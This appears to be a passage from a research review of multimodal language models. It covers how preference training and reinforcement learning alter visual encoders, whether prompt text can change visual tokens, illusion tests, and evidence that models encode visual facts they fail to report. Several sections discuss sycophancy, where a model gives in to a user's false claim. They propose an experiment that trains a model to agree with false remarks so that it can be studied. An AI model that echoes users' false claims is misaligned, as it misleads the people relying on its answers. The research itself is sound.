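After PIVOT, the smaller SigLIP2 encoder did better than the original large one. But much of the improvement over the original probably came from the roughly three million ordinary examples used to train both the DPO and SFT versions. Using DPO instead of SFT for the last 20,000 examples added 1.0 to 1.3 points. The gain over the original also shrank when the whole new model, including the encoder, was trained. For the smaller SigLIP2 encoder, it fell from 3.2 points to 0.7.

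The models' answers also improved, and more cautious answering doesn't fully explain the improvement. On POPE, which asks equally often about present and absent objects, the reported precision and recall imply that $d'$ was about 2.5 after DPO and 2.2 after SFT for the smallest model, and about 2.5 and 2.4 for the next size up. The larger model's bias had also shifted slightly toward answering no.

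DPO's benefit depends on the data. When Song and colleagues used only pairs whose preferred answer had fewer than 30 words, DPO's advantage over SFT on the 16 benchmarks fell from 1.9 to 0.8 points for one model and from 1.7 to 0.5 for another. Too much DPO lowered scores. With the other settings unchanged, the average was 61.4 after 60,000 pairs and 54.7 after 150,000, with the largest losses on text and charts. These scores can't show whether the encoder got worse or only the answers did.

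### What reinforcement learning changes in the language model

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Xirui Li, Ming Li and Tianyi Zhou reach a less favorable conclusion about vision. They studied three published training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1. All three start from a Qwen model, apply SFT and then use reinforcement learning with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and visual tasks. The developers released the model from each stage, so Li, Li and Zhou could examine the stages separately.

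They first tested what different layers do in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers. They made pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a word or the number of objects, and used activation patching to swap the visual tokens between them, one layer at a time. Recognizing objects depended mainly on the first third of the layers, while reading, counting and locating objects also depended on the middle third. To find the layers used for reasoning, they skipped each layer in turn while the model solved text-only mathematics problems. Skipping layers in the last third hurt performance most.

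Next they measured how training had changed the parameters. SFT and reinforcement learning both changed the middle layers most, but the structure of the changes differed. Each layer's change is a matrix that can be decomposed into independent directions ordered by size. In the middle and late layers, reinforcement learning concentrated its changes in fewer directions than SFT did. In those layers, attention from the words of the model's reasoning to the visual tokens was also stronger than after SFT. That looks like a change in how the model uses visual information, since it can use the same information more without encoding it any better.

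Li, Li and Zhou used three scores to test the effect on answers:

- **Vision** is the share of general picture questions that a model gets right with the picture and wrong with a black image.
- **Alignment** is the share of illustrated mathematics problems that it gets right both from the picture and from a written description of it.
- **Reasoning** is accuracy on text-only mathematics.

They then built hybrids by copying blocks of layers from the reinforcement-learning model into the SFT model. The hybrid in this table has the middle and late layers of the reinforcement-learning model.

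| Recipe | Score | After SFT | Hybrid | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | Vision | 47 | 42 | 42 |
| | Alignment | 55 | 59 | 61 |
| | Reasoning | 78 | 81 | 78 |
| MMR1 | Vision | 44 | 37 | 50 |
| | Alignment | 46 | 51 | 54 |
| | Reasoning | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | Vision | 40 | 42 | 35 |
| | Alignment | 56 | 59 | 59 |
| | Reasoning | 81 | 85 | 88 |

The hybrid improved alignment and reasoning in all three recipes but lowered the vision score in two. Full reinforcement learning also lowered the vision score in two of the three. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the reliable improvement from reinforcement learning is in the link between vision and reasoning, and that it comes through the middle and late layers.

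The evidence for the location is weaker than for the general pattern. In MMR1, copying only the early layers raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79, but the model with all of the reinforcement learning changes scored only 62. It would be odd for a third of the changes to improve mathematical reasoning more than all of them together, so mixing layers from two models probably also affects the score.

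### The freezing experiment

Li, Li and Zhou repeated the OpenMMReasoner reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen at a time to test whether the middle and late layers are necessary.

| Training | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
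| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

The paper's numbers don't support its claim that freezing the late layers eliminates the gains. With those layers frozen, reasoning still rose from 26 to 34, as it did when nothing was frozen, and alignment kept six of its eight points of improvement. Even on a test with 500 questions, a score of 29 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between 29 and 27 may be chance. Freezing the middle layers didn't remove the gains either. That run had the highest reasoning score, and its alignment score matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

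The largest effect in the table is on vision. With the middle layers frozen, the vision score fell to 25, which is 8 points lower than with nothing frozen and 9 lower than before reinforcement learning. The middle layers may need to adapt for the model to keep using the picture while the surrounding layers change. If so, they matter more for vision than the paper's conclusion suggests.

But a lower vision score doesn't have to mean worse vision. The definition implies

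$$\text{vision} = P(\text{right with picture}) - P(\text{right with and without picture})$$

Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of questions right with the picture, including 30 per cent that it would also get right with a black image. Its vision score is the difference, 40. If reinforcement learning makes it a better guesser and it now gets 35 per cent right with a black image, its vision score falls to 35, although it still gets 70 per cent right with the picture.

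The experiment also lacks a proper control. The frozen runs used small batches on two processors, while the unfrozen model seems to be the one OpenMMReasoner's developers released. Some of the differences could therefore come from the smaller training run. Testing conditions must also have differed between this experiment and the merging experiment, because the released SFT model scored 26 on reasoning here and 78 there.

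### Why a better encoder need not give a better vision score

These results are compatible with Song's because the two teams rewarded and measured different things. The responses in Song's pairs often differed over a visual detail, such as the pattern on a curtain, so representing that detail more clearly in the encoder would help reduce the loss. A reward for solving mathematics problems may improve the encoder little if the model can already read the diagram and makes its mistakes in the algebra.

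The two studies also made different comparisons. Song and colleagues tested whether DPO produces a better encoder than SFT when both start from the same model, while Li, Li and Zhou asked whether reinforcement learning adds anything after SFT. Their merging and freezing experiments divided up the language model's layers but never tested the encoder separately.

Finally, probe results and vision scores can change independently. The model's language layers may not use information that Song's probes can read from the encoder. The vision score could also fall without any change in the encoder if later layers use its output less.

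### What models lose in training and what they only stop saying

The same problem arises in research on forgetting. When a model learns a new task and gets worse at an old one, it may have lost the relevant representations, or it may have kept them and changed its answers.

An early experiment with images suggested that fine-tuning changes what a model says rather than what it perceives. *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) compared LLaVA's accuracy at naming what pictures show with the accuracy of its vision encoder alone. After fine-tuning on one set of pictures, LLaVA got worse at others, and it often ignored the question and answered with text from the set it had just learned.

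*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) gives clearer evidence from models trained on three tasks in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, and answering questions about pathology images. After the counting stage, some models were too prone to answer with numbers, and their scores on unrelated tests dropped. After the pathology stage, this tendency faded and the scores recovered. Training on pathology images is unlikely to have restored lost knowledge about everyday pictures, so the models had probably kept that knowledge throughout.

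Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured answers and representations separately. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol can be written in several equivalent ways. Then they fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of those ways. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms, but for a long time they still represented them as equivalent to the forms that remained, and could still use them to predict what came next. The representations deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training, as random noise in the updates added up. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the two times scale as

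$$t_{\text{answers}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representations}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Training at a tenth of the rate would therefore take 10 times as long to suppress an answer but 100 times as long to erode the representation behind it. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

They used SFT and no images, so this is indirect evidence about preference training, but it suggests that a short run at a low learning rate would change what a model says well before random drift damaged what it represents. Representations can also change without random drift. Song's encoders changed after just 20,000 pairs, probably because the loss directly targeted the visual details that separated the two answers.

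Some visual representations get worse even without reward-based training. *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applied linear probes to the visual tokens at each layer of several language models. In the middle layers, the averaged tokens became less useful for classifying images, and tokens from different objects became harder to tell apart. The paper describes this as sacrificing visual quality to generate language, though some of the information might instead have moved to text tokens, which these probes didn't examine. Researchers who find poor visual representations in a model's middle layers after preference training therefore need to compare them with the representations from before that training.

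Several studies find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the amount of forgetting depends on how far training moves the probabilities of a model's answers from their starting point. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) taught a multimodal model to solve jigsaw puzzles, and attributes the advantage to the training data. SFT also caused much less forgetting when it used answers sampled from a model trained by reinforcement learning. A difference in training data can't explain the gap between Song's two copies, which learned from the same preferred answers.

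Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT isn't always large. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did better than SFT on Qwen2-VL-2B but still caused significant forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found severe forgetting with both methods, and argues that older benchmarks can hide it because models may have seen the questions during pretraining. All four comparisons measure only the models' answers, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning preserves visual representations or only the ability to answer correctly.

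### The missing experiment on approval

Song and colleagues showed that a reward can change a multimodal model's visual encoder. They rewarded better descriptions, and the encoder improved. No published study appears to have rewarded a model for winning people's approval and then measured its encoder, so nobody has shown that a reward can shift the encoder's representations toward what pleases people.

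Related work covers parts of the question. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training on human preferences can make a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief, but it deals with text responses, not vision. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) links a model's resistance to users who repeatedly insist on falsehoods with how closely its visual processing matches the early visual cortex. This link might mean that some kinds of encoder make models harder to mislead, but it wouldn't show that a reward for agreeing had altered an encoder.

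The experiment would need only a moderate amount of compute, since training an encoder with PIVOT took 18 hours on eight H100 processors. Researchers could keep Song's images, add a false remark from a user to each question, and train one copy of the model to prefer the answer that agrees with the remark. They would train a second copy on the same pairs with the preferences reversed. They would have to confirm that the first copy had become more sycophantic before testing its encoder on new images.

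A probe for distortion in the visual encoder has to test a fact that the reward encouraged the model to get wrong, such as the colour of a lit traffic light. ImageNet is the wrong test because an encoder could put every traffic light in the "traffic light" category while losing track of which lamp was lit. Accuracy could even rise if the same training sharpened the outlines of objects. The probe's errors also have to lean towards the answers that earned approval. If red and green lamps merely become harder to tell apart, the encoder has got worse without becoming biased towards those answers.

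## Whether the wording of a prompt changes what the model sees

Whether a prompt can affect the visual tokens depends mostly on whether its words come before or after the picture.

In most multimodal models, each position in the sequence can read only itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this rule. When position $i$ gathers information, the language model gives each position $j$ a relevance score $s_{ij}$, adds a mask value $M_{ij}$, and turns the results into weights:

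$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}+M_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+M_{ik}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

Later positions get an attention weight of zero, because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero. Adding layers doesn't let later tokens influence earlier ones. In the first layer, the token for a traffic light's lamp depends only on what comes before it. The second layer takes first-layer states with the same limit as input, and so on up to the last layer. A photograph followed by "What colour is the light?" therefore produces exactly the same visual tokens as the same photograph followed by "The light is green, isn't it?". Veikherman and colleagues rely on this when they treat the visual tokens of LLaVA and Qwen as containing only information from the image.

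The model also keeps what it has computed. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes how it stores the keys and values of each visual token, the vectors that later positions use to find and retrieve information about the image. These stay fixed for the rest of the conversation. If the model answers "red" and the user objects that the light is green, the objection can change how later positions read the stored vectors or which word the model finally chooses, but it can't change the vectors themselves. Most user pressure comes after the image, so in models of this kind the failures it causes are in how the model uses or reports the stored information. Preference training can make the model give in more easily, but it doesn't do so by making the model re-encode the image when the user objects.

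The model may also come to rely less on the stored information as it writes. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) tested this with questions that required counting objects by colour. Partway through an answer, the experimenters replaced the stored image information with that of a picture in which the objects had different colours, leaving the text unchanged. The swap pushed answers towards the new picture's count, but the effect was smaller once the model had written down the colours it needed. A model that has already written "the light is green" may therefore keep building on that sentence, even though the evidence for red is still available.

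### Where words can reach the image

The mask stops later words from affecting visual tokens, but earlier words still can. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the usual order as system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), image, then question, so some text precedes the image even in an ordinary request. In a long conversation, everything the user has already written precedes a newly uploaded photograph. If a user writes "I'm sure that light was green" and then sends the picture, that claim can affect the visual tokens.

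Putting the whole question before the image often makes answers worse, even though it could tell the model what to look for. In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) placed the image at four positions in multiple-choice prompts and read each model's choice from a single pass, without letting it write anything. Across seven models, moving the image from first to last changed 41.0 per cent of choices and lowered average accuracy from 70.8 to 52.2 per cent. The four Qwen models lost about 10 points and the three others about 30. One likely reason is that the models had mostly learned from prompts with the image first.

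If an experiment moves a user's remark in front of the image and accuracy falls, the remark may have changed how the model encodes the image, or the unfamiliar order may have lowered accuracy by itself. In Zhang's tests, putting a general instruction before the image changed 4.2 per cent of choices but left accuracy the same. An experimenter could therefore put only the remark before the image, keep the question after it, and use a neutral remark of the same length as a control.

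Some models relax the mask. In *PaliGemma* (2024), the image comes first, but its tokens can attend to the text that follows. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Understanding*, made a similar change to other language models during supervised fine-tuning, because they thought it a weakness that visual tokens stay the same whatever the question. Average performance on 12 benchmarks rose by 6.2 per cent. With the mask relaxed, however, a false remark after the image can also alter the visual tokens.

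Other designs feed the prompt's text into the vision encoder. In *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*, Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues (2025) built one in which the question can influence every image patch at every layer. On nine benchmarks, it beat an ordinary encoder with the same additional training by 1.5 points in a small model and 1.3 in a larger one. It also did well with a generic question, so part of the benefit probably came from better training rather than from the specific question. In *iGVLM* (2026), one branch of the encoder adapts to the instruction, another stays frozen and receives no text, and the model combines the two. This would be convenient for experiments, because the frozen branch shows how the image is encoded without the user's words.

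Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, measured how much a word can change an encoder's output. They added small text-reading layers to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and froze its original parameters. Then they edited objects such as a fruit bowl into photographs of kitchens and other scenes, and tested whether the encoder's summary of one picture could be used to find others containing the same object. The original encoder succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time, because it produced similar summaries for all kitchens. The new version, prompted with the object's name, succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time.

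Naming the wrong object lowered this score by 48.3 points, to slightly above the original encoder's. CLIP and SigLIP, whose image encoders take no text input, were unaffected. A wrong name therefore seems to remove the benefit of the right one, perhaps because the encoder searches for something else. The experiment doesn't show that the encoder represents an absent object as present when the prompt names it, which would be closer to encoding a red lamp as green.

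Cross-attention designs, by contrast, keep the image's vectors out of the sequence of words (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025, *CASA*). Text positions draw on these vectors through separate attention layers, and in the basic version nothing in the language model updates them, so even a remark that comes before the image can't change them. Böhle and colleagues converted Qwen2.5-VL-3B to this design and kept most of its performance, so researchers could compare the converted model with the original. If a false remark before the image misleads both equally often, changes in the image's vectors probably aren't what makes the remark effective.

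The last exception involves models that can crop, zoom into or draw on an image while they reason, which *S1-VL* (2026) calls "thinking with images". Each new crop enters the sequence after the user's remarks, so its visual tokens can attend to them. The same is true if software loads the original photograph a second time. The remarks can also influence where the model crops. A model that zooms in on a green shop sign because the user mentioned something green is looking in the wrong place, but it may still encode the sign accurately.

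It is less clear how much these models use what they retrieve. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that most of the gains from training models to use visual tools come from the models' own abilities, not from the images the tools return. So looking at the image again may do little to correct a model that has already accepted the user's claim.

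### What a question does to the visual tokens

Words can reach the visual tokens, but they may not change anything important there. Song, Lepori and Pavlick looked for such changes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B by putting the text before the image. Most of their pictures showed two or three simple shapes, such as a red heart and a green triangle, and each shape filled its own block of visual tokens.

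They first trained probes to tell whether a prompt had asked about a given shape, using only the visual tokens for that shape. If the prompt was "What shapes are above the green square?", the probe had to pick out the shape above the square. Accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers but peaked in the middle and late layers, where the model had, in effect, marked the relevant shape. When the question was removed or replaced with a plain description, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, so the probe wasn't relying on a cue in the picture itself.

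To test whether the mark affects answers, Song, Lepori and Pavlick took the average difference between a shape's tokens when the prompt asked about it and when it didn't, and added this difference to the tokens of another shape. In a picture with one green shape, adding the mark to a blue cross could make Qwen count two green shapes. These edits changed about 60 per cent of correct counts and nearly all correct answers to the yes-or-no and spatial questions. Random edits of the same size changed fewer answers. A mark taken from one task usually worked on others, although the one from spatial questions transferred poorly to counting. The method also worked on ordinary photographs.

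The second effect concerns the attributes themselves. For each colour and shape, the researchers found a direction in the model's activity by averaging the tokens of all objects with that attribute and subtracting the average for all objects. They did this without any text. If $\mu_{\text{red}}$ is the average for red objects and $\mu$ the overall average, the strength of red in a token $h$ is

$$h \cdot \frac{\mu_{\text{red}} - \mu}{\lVert \mu_{\text{red}} - \mu \rVert}$$

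The prompt "Focus on the shape of each object" made shapes stronger on this measure, and "Focus on the color" did the same for colours. When the prompt singled out one object by its position, that object's shape and colour became stronger in the late layers, several layers after the mark had appeared. The directions for colours and shapes that weren't in the picture changed little.

Finally, the researchers froze the tokens of the object in question partway through the model, so that later layers couldn't update them. The gap between the scores for its true colour and the other object's colour shrank, so updating these tokens helps the model to answer. But freezing stops every kind of update, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of amplification. Adding a colour direction by hand gives stronger support for amplification. It moved the scores much more when added to the tokens of the object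 in question than when added to the other object's tokens.

### Attention or penetration

By one standard, Pylyshyn's demand for semantic coherence, these results look like cognitive penetration. The prompt changed what the visual tokens contained, and the change matched what the prompt was about. A prompt about colour strengthened the tokens' encoding of colour, and a prompt about the left-hand object strengthened their encoding of that object's attributes.

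But attention does all of this too. The mark shows which object matters but does not specify its colour, and amplification makes a red object more distinctly red. Firestone and Scholl would compare it to a tinted lens. Attention also fits the evidence better, because nothing in these experiments made an object look like something it wasn't. The prompts asked questions or gave instructions, except in a control for the first probe, which used descriptions of absent shapes. The researchers used those descriptions only to test for the mark, and did not measure whether naming an absent colour shifted an object towards that colour.

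The two effects should be easy to separate in a model. Let $x$ be the lamp's position on a scale where positive numbers mean red and negative numbers mean green, and let $x'$ be its position after the model has read some words:

$$x' = gx + b$$

Attention to colour would raise the gain $g$, while a false claim that distorted the encoding would change the shift $b$. Suppose the model encodes a red lamp as 2 and a green one as −2. A gain of 1.5 moves them to 3 and −3, which makes the colours easier to tell apart. A shift of −2.5 alone moves them to −0.5 and −4.5, so they are as far apart as before, but the red lamp is now on the green side. Researchers could estimate $g$ and $b$ by putting "the light is green" before matched photographs of red and green lamps.

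Researchers would have to be careful with the probe, because visual tokens that can attend to the word "green" may only hold a copy of it, much as a person can remember what somebody said while seeing something different. One control would be a remark that uses the word for something else, such as "the bus is green". If both remarks shift the lamp's tokens equally, the probe is probably picking up the word. If only the remark about the light shifts them, researchers could patch the lamp's tokens into a run without any remark. If the model then answered "green", that would show that the altered tokens are enough to mislead it.

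Liu and colleagues provide the closest existing evidence. They tested the effect of putting false text before images in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They used the stored visual information to label the parts of driving scenes and scored the labels on night-time photographs of motorways.

| Text before the image | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4 |
| Correct description of the time and place | 68.2 |
| A sentence about croissants and tea | 63.2 |
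| Incorrect description, a city street by day | 62.1 |

The content of the text matters, since a correct description helped and an incorrect one did slightly more harm than an irrelevant one. On a different task, matching the same part of an object in two pictures, the score was 46.1 without text, 45.8 with the irrelevant sentence and 44.9 with the wrong name for the object. These small losses show that the visual information became less useful, but not that the encoding of a night scene came to resemble that of a daytime one. Whether a false claim can change how a model encodes a colour is still an open question, and it matters more for sycophancy than a general loss of useful visual information does.

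### Illusions that survive the truth

When people learn the truth about an illusion but still see it, that is the classic sign that their knowledge doesn't reach their perception. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) gave a version of this test, covering 25 illusions, to two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model answered with extended thinking off and on, for 460,800 answers in all.

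Famous illusions are a poor test on their own, because models' training data describes them. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered classic figures so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by making two discs that are usually equal differ in size. GPT-5, an older model, was right about 91.7 per cent of the original figures and 4.5 per cent of the altered ones. When the parts that cause the illusion were missing, its accuracy also fell, from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent, so some of the changes were hard to detect in any case. The larger drop on the full figures suggests that GPT-5 recognized them and gave the textbook answer.

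Watanabe therefore drew 300 new pictures. Each illusion came in a normal version, a reversed version, and a control without the parts that cause the effect. For 13 illusions, such as the Müller-Lyer lines, the question was which of two sides looked longer, larger or lighter, and reversing the figure moved the illusion to the other side. The other 12 had yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contained a triangle.

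Each picture came with eight levels of instruction. One gave a false fact, one asked neutrally which line looked longer, and one warned the model not to let appearances fool it. Another asked which line was *actually* longer. The next three revealed, in turn, that the picture was an illusion, what kind it was, and its name. The last stated the true answer and asked, "Even so, which line looks longer?"

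A model might always favour the word "top". To cancel such habits, Watanabe counted only the answers that named a side, and calculated the share that named the side the illusion favours:

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{illusion side}}}{n_{\text{illusion side}} + n_{\text{other side}}}$$

Suppose a model ignores the arrowheads and answers "top" 80 per cent of the time. If the illusion favours the top line in the normal picture, 80 per cent of the model's answers agree with the illusion there, but only 20 per cent do in the reversed picture, so $D$ over both pictures is 0.5. A higher value means the answers follow the arrowheads. The table averages $D$ over the two-sided illusions.

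| Model | Illusion answers, asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers, after hearing the truth | $D$, neutral question | $D$, after hearing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The models almost never gave the illusion answer when asked what was physically true, except for Haiku without thinking. They often gave it when asked how the picture looked, even after being told the truth. The phrase "even so" invites an answer other than "same", which may inflate the numbers in the third column. But it can't explain why $D$ was so high for Sonnet, because the wording doesn't favour either side.

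### Seeing an illusion or knowing about it

In a model with a causal mask and the image placed before the text, the visual tokens would be identical at all eight levels, so no instruction could remove an illusion from them. The models appear to behave as people do, but if Claude works this way, the persistence of its answers is no evidence of how well its perception resists knowledge, because the design guarantees the result.

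The correct answers about physical fact are ambiguous too. Sonnet could have compared the lines, or recognized a Müller-Lyer figure and remembered that the lines are equal. Watanabe also included control pictures, without arrowheads, in which the lines really differed by 10 per cent. The models chose the correct side in 99 or 100 per cent of cases, except for Haiku without thinking, which did so in 77 per cent. These results show that the models can detect such a difference, but not that they rely on this ability when shown a famous figure. Sun's altered figures would test that better.

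For some illusions, recognition is clearly at work. Five of the control pictures drew the illusion answer nearly as often as the illusions did, or more often:

- The models called the Fraser spiral a spiral even when Watanabe had removed the twist that makes its circles look like one.
- They reported a triangle in the Kanizsa figure when its notched discs faced outwards and no longer suggested one.
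- They described the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern as moving or shimmering without the features that cause this in people.
- They also said that the control version of the rotating snakes was turning. Sonnet with thinking nevertheless named the predicted direction of rotation in the real illusion, with a $D$ of 0.99, so only for Haiku does the answer seem to come from the figure alone.

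In a preliminary check, summaries of the models' thinking named the illusion and its usual answer before giving a reply.

The measure $D$ rules out recognition in which the overall shape of a figure triggers a stock answer, but not a more detailed kind. A model trained on text that describes lines with splayed heads as looking longer can detect the splayed heads in either version and get a $D$ of 1 without any distortion in how it encodes length. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data can't distinguish this from a human-like illusion.

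Older results make learning a plausible explanation. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, asked several open models to judge colours either "based on pixel values" or "based on human perception". The wording made little difference to the models' answers. The researchers also trained a model to give both kinds of answer, so a model can learn the distinction from examples. The effect of Watanabe's warning about appearances also fits this explanation. Such a warning doesn't make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal to a person, but it reduced the models' illusion answers, especially with thinking. The models may have responded to the warning as a cue to report the physical fact.

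To test the effect of false statements, Watanabe told the models that the side opposite the illusion was slightly larger, then asked which side looked larger. On control pictures that gave no reason to prefer either side, about 84 per cent of Sonnet's answers that picked a side agreed with the statement. On the illusions, most of them contradicted it. Haiku's results are harder to use because, with thinking off, it tended to contradict the statement even on the control pictures, apparently taking the words "even so" as a cue to disagree. Sonnet, at least, usually followed the user's claim unless the picture, or what Sonnet knew about the picture, favoured the other side.

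An open model would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a probe to estimate length from the visual tokens of lines without arrowheads, then apply it to Müller-Lyer lines of equal length. If the probe gives a greater length for the line with splayed heads, the illusion is already in the encoding. If it gives equal lengths and the model still answers that one line looks longer, the answer must come from somewhere else, most likely from what the model has learned about people.

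## What models encode about an image but do not report

A model that calls a red light green may still have encoded that the light is red. Fu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hidden in plain sight* that vision-language models underuse their visual representations. Veikherman and colleagues summarize that work as showing that information easily recovered from the intermediate layers of a vision encoder may have no influence on the answer. Later studies have tried to measure how many errors this explains and have tested whether a model uses the information that researchers can read from it.

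### How many errors have the evidence behind them

Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 busy photographs. Each question included a list of possible answers, which had 11 words for colours. The photographs came with a box or outline around each object, so the researchers knew which visual tokens covered it.

Their probe uses a method called the logit lens. A model normally computes its scores for words from the final layer, but the logit lens applies the same calculation to a visual token in any layer to show which words rank highest. For a red traffic light, the probe calculates the share of other colour words that rank below "red". If nine of the other ten do, the token scores 0.9. The probe averages these scores over the object in each layer and passes the averages to a simple classifier trained on labelled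 photographs. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object, and the evidence counts as encoded only if both probes detect it. Given a true description and a false one, the two probes together rank the true one higher 95 per cent of the time for LLaVA and 91 per cent for Qwen.

When LLaVA gave a wrong answer, the probes found evidence for the right one in 84.4 per cent of cases, compared with 70.0 per cent for Qwen. Veikherman and colleagues call these cases failures of utilization, a term that covers both evidence that never affects the answer and evidence that something else outweighs. Their figures therefore distinguish failures of encoding from failures at the two later stages, use and reporting, but don't distinguish those two from each other.

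### How wrong the probe could be

Let $\mu$ be the share of errors in which the model really encoded the evidence, and $p$ the share in which the probe reports it. If the probe detects evidence that is there with probability $h$, and reports evidence that isn't there with probability $f$, then

$$p = \mu h + (1-\mu) f$$

Nobody can measure $f$ directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues estimate it by adding noise to the object, enough to weaken the signal but not enough to hide the answer from a person. They assume that the probe gives false positives no more often on real errors than it reports evidence in these noisy pictures. If the probe also never misses anything, so that $h$ is 1, this gives the lowest possible value of $\mu$:

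$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{1-p}{1-f_{\text{noisy}}}$$

The result is at least 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. These bounds imply that the probe still classified roughly 31 per cent of LLaVA's noisy pictures and 23 per cent of Qwen's as containing evidence.

The noisy pictures may understate the probe's false-positive rate, because noise obscures what an object is as well as its colour. In an ordinary photograph, a model might recognize a stop sign, fail to encode its colour, and still rank "red" highly because stop signs usually are red. But the false-positive rate would have to reach about 69 per cent for LLaVA, and 40 per cent for Qwen, before unused evidence explained only half the errors. The conclusion is therefore less secure for Qwen.

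The labels may also inflate the estimate. To reduce the labels to 11 colours, the researchers counted beige and ivory as white, and off-white as grey. A model that calls a beige sofa brown is marked wrong, though it may have encoded the colour correctly. If "white" also ranks highly in its visual tokens, the error counts as a failure to use what the model encoded, even though the mismatch is over what to call beige.

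Probes can also miss information that a model reports correctly. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five concepts that a model identified correctly at least 93 per cent of the time, while the best of three linear probes reached at most 67 per cent. Three of the concepts concerned part of a person, such as the hair or skin, which covers only a few visual tokens. The probes read an average over a larger area, which may have diluted the signal. Veikherman and colleagues also average over the object, so the model may encode some of the evidence they count as missing.

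### Redrawing the picture from the last layer

A picture of a five-legged horse is a good test of whether a model has seen the image, because a model that relies on general knowledge will say the horse has four legs. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested three small models, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models got almost none right.

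The researchers then tried to redraw each picture from only the final-layer states of its visual tokens. They froze the model and trained a small network, using only ordinary photographs, to pass these states to an image generator. If the visual tokens had lost the extra leg, the generator would probably not have drawn it. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the unusual number in 93.4 per cent of them for Qwen2.5-VL and 97.8 per cent for each of the other models.

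The redrawn picture is good evidence that the extra leg survived, because nobody trained the generator to look for unusual legs. But the visual tokens could preserve the outline of each leg without representing that there are five, since people did the counting in this experiment. The number five may therefore not qualify as encoded, even if the leg does, when the standard is how easily later layers can use the information.

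Nurgazy, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2026) looked for the correct count inside four models by training probes on five sets of counting questions. They found that nonlinear probes could reliably detect when a model had miscounted, and they take this as a sign that models often encode the correct count. It might be, but a probe could also detect likely mistakes from how crowded a picture is, without any information about the exact number of objects.

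Li and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake. A model was shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image and give the rind's usual colour. It answered "red" instead of "green". If poor encoding were the whole problem, the model would fall back on its prior knowledge of watermelons, but it failed to do so even when asked.

### Readable is not the same as used

The model predicts the next word from the final-layer state at the last position in the sequence, which receives information from the visual tokens in earlier layers. No later part of the model uses the visual tokens' own final-layer states. Since the model computed those states from earlier ones, the redrawn horses still show that information about the fifth leg was present in earlier layers, but not that it ever reached the last position.

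*Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) tested when models stop collecting information from the visual tokens, by corrupting those tokens at one layer at a time. In one model, corruption at any layer up to about the 23rd reduced accuracy to the level of always giving the most common answer. Later corruption had no effect. In Chameleon, the crucial layers were much earlier, around the 8th to the 11th. A probe that succeeds on the visual tokens after these layers is detecting information that can no longer reach the answer from there.

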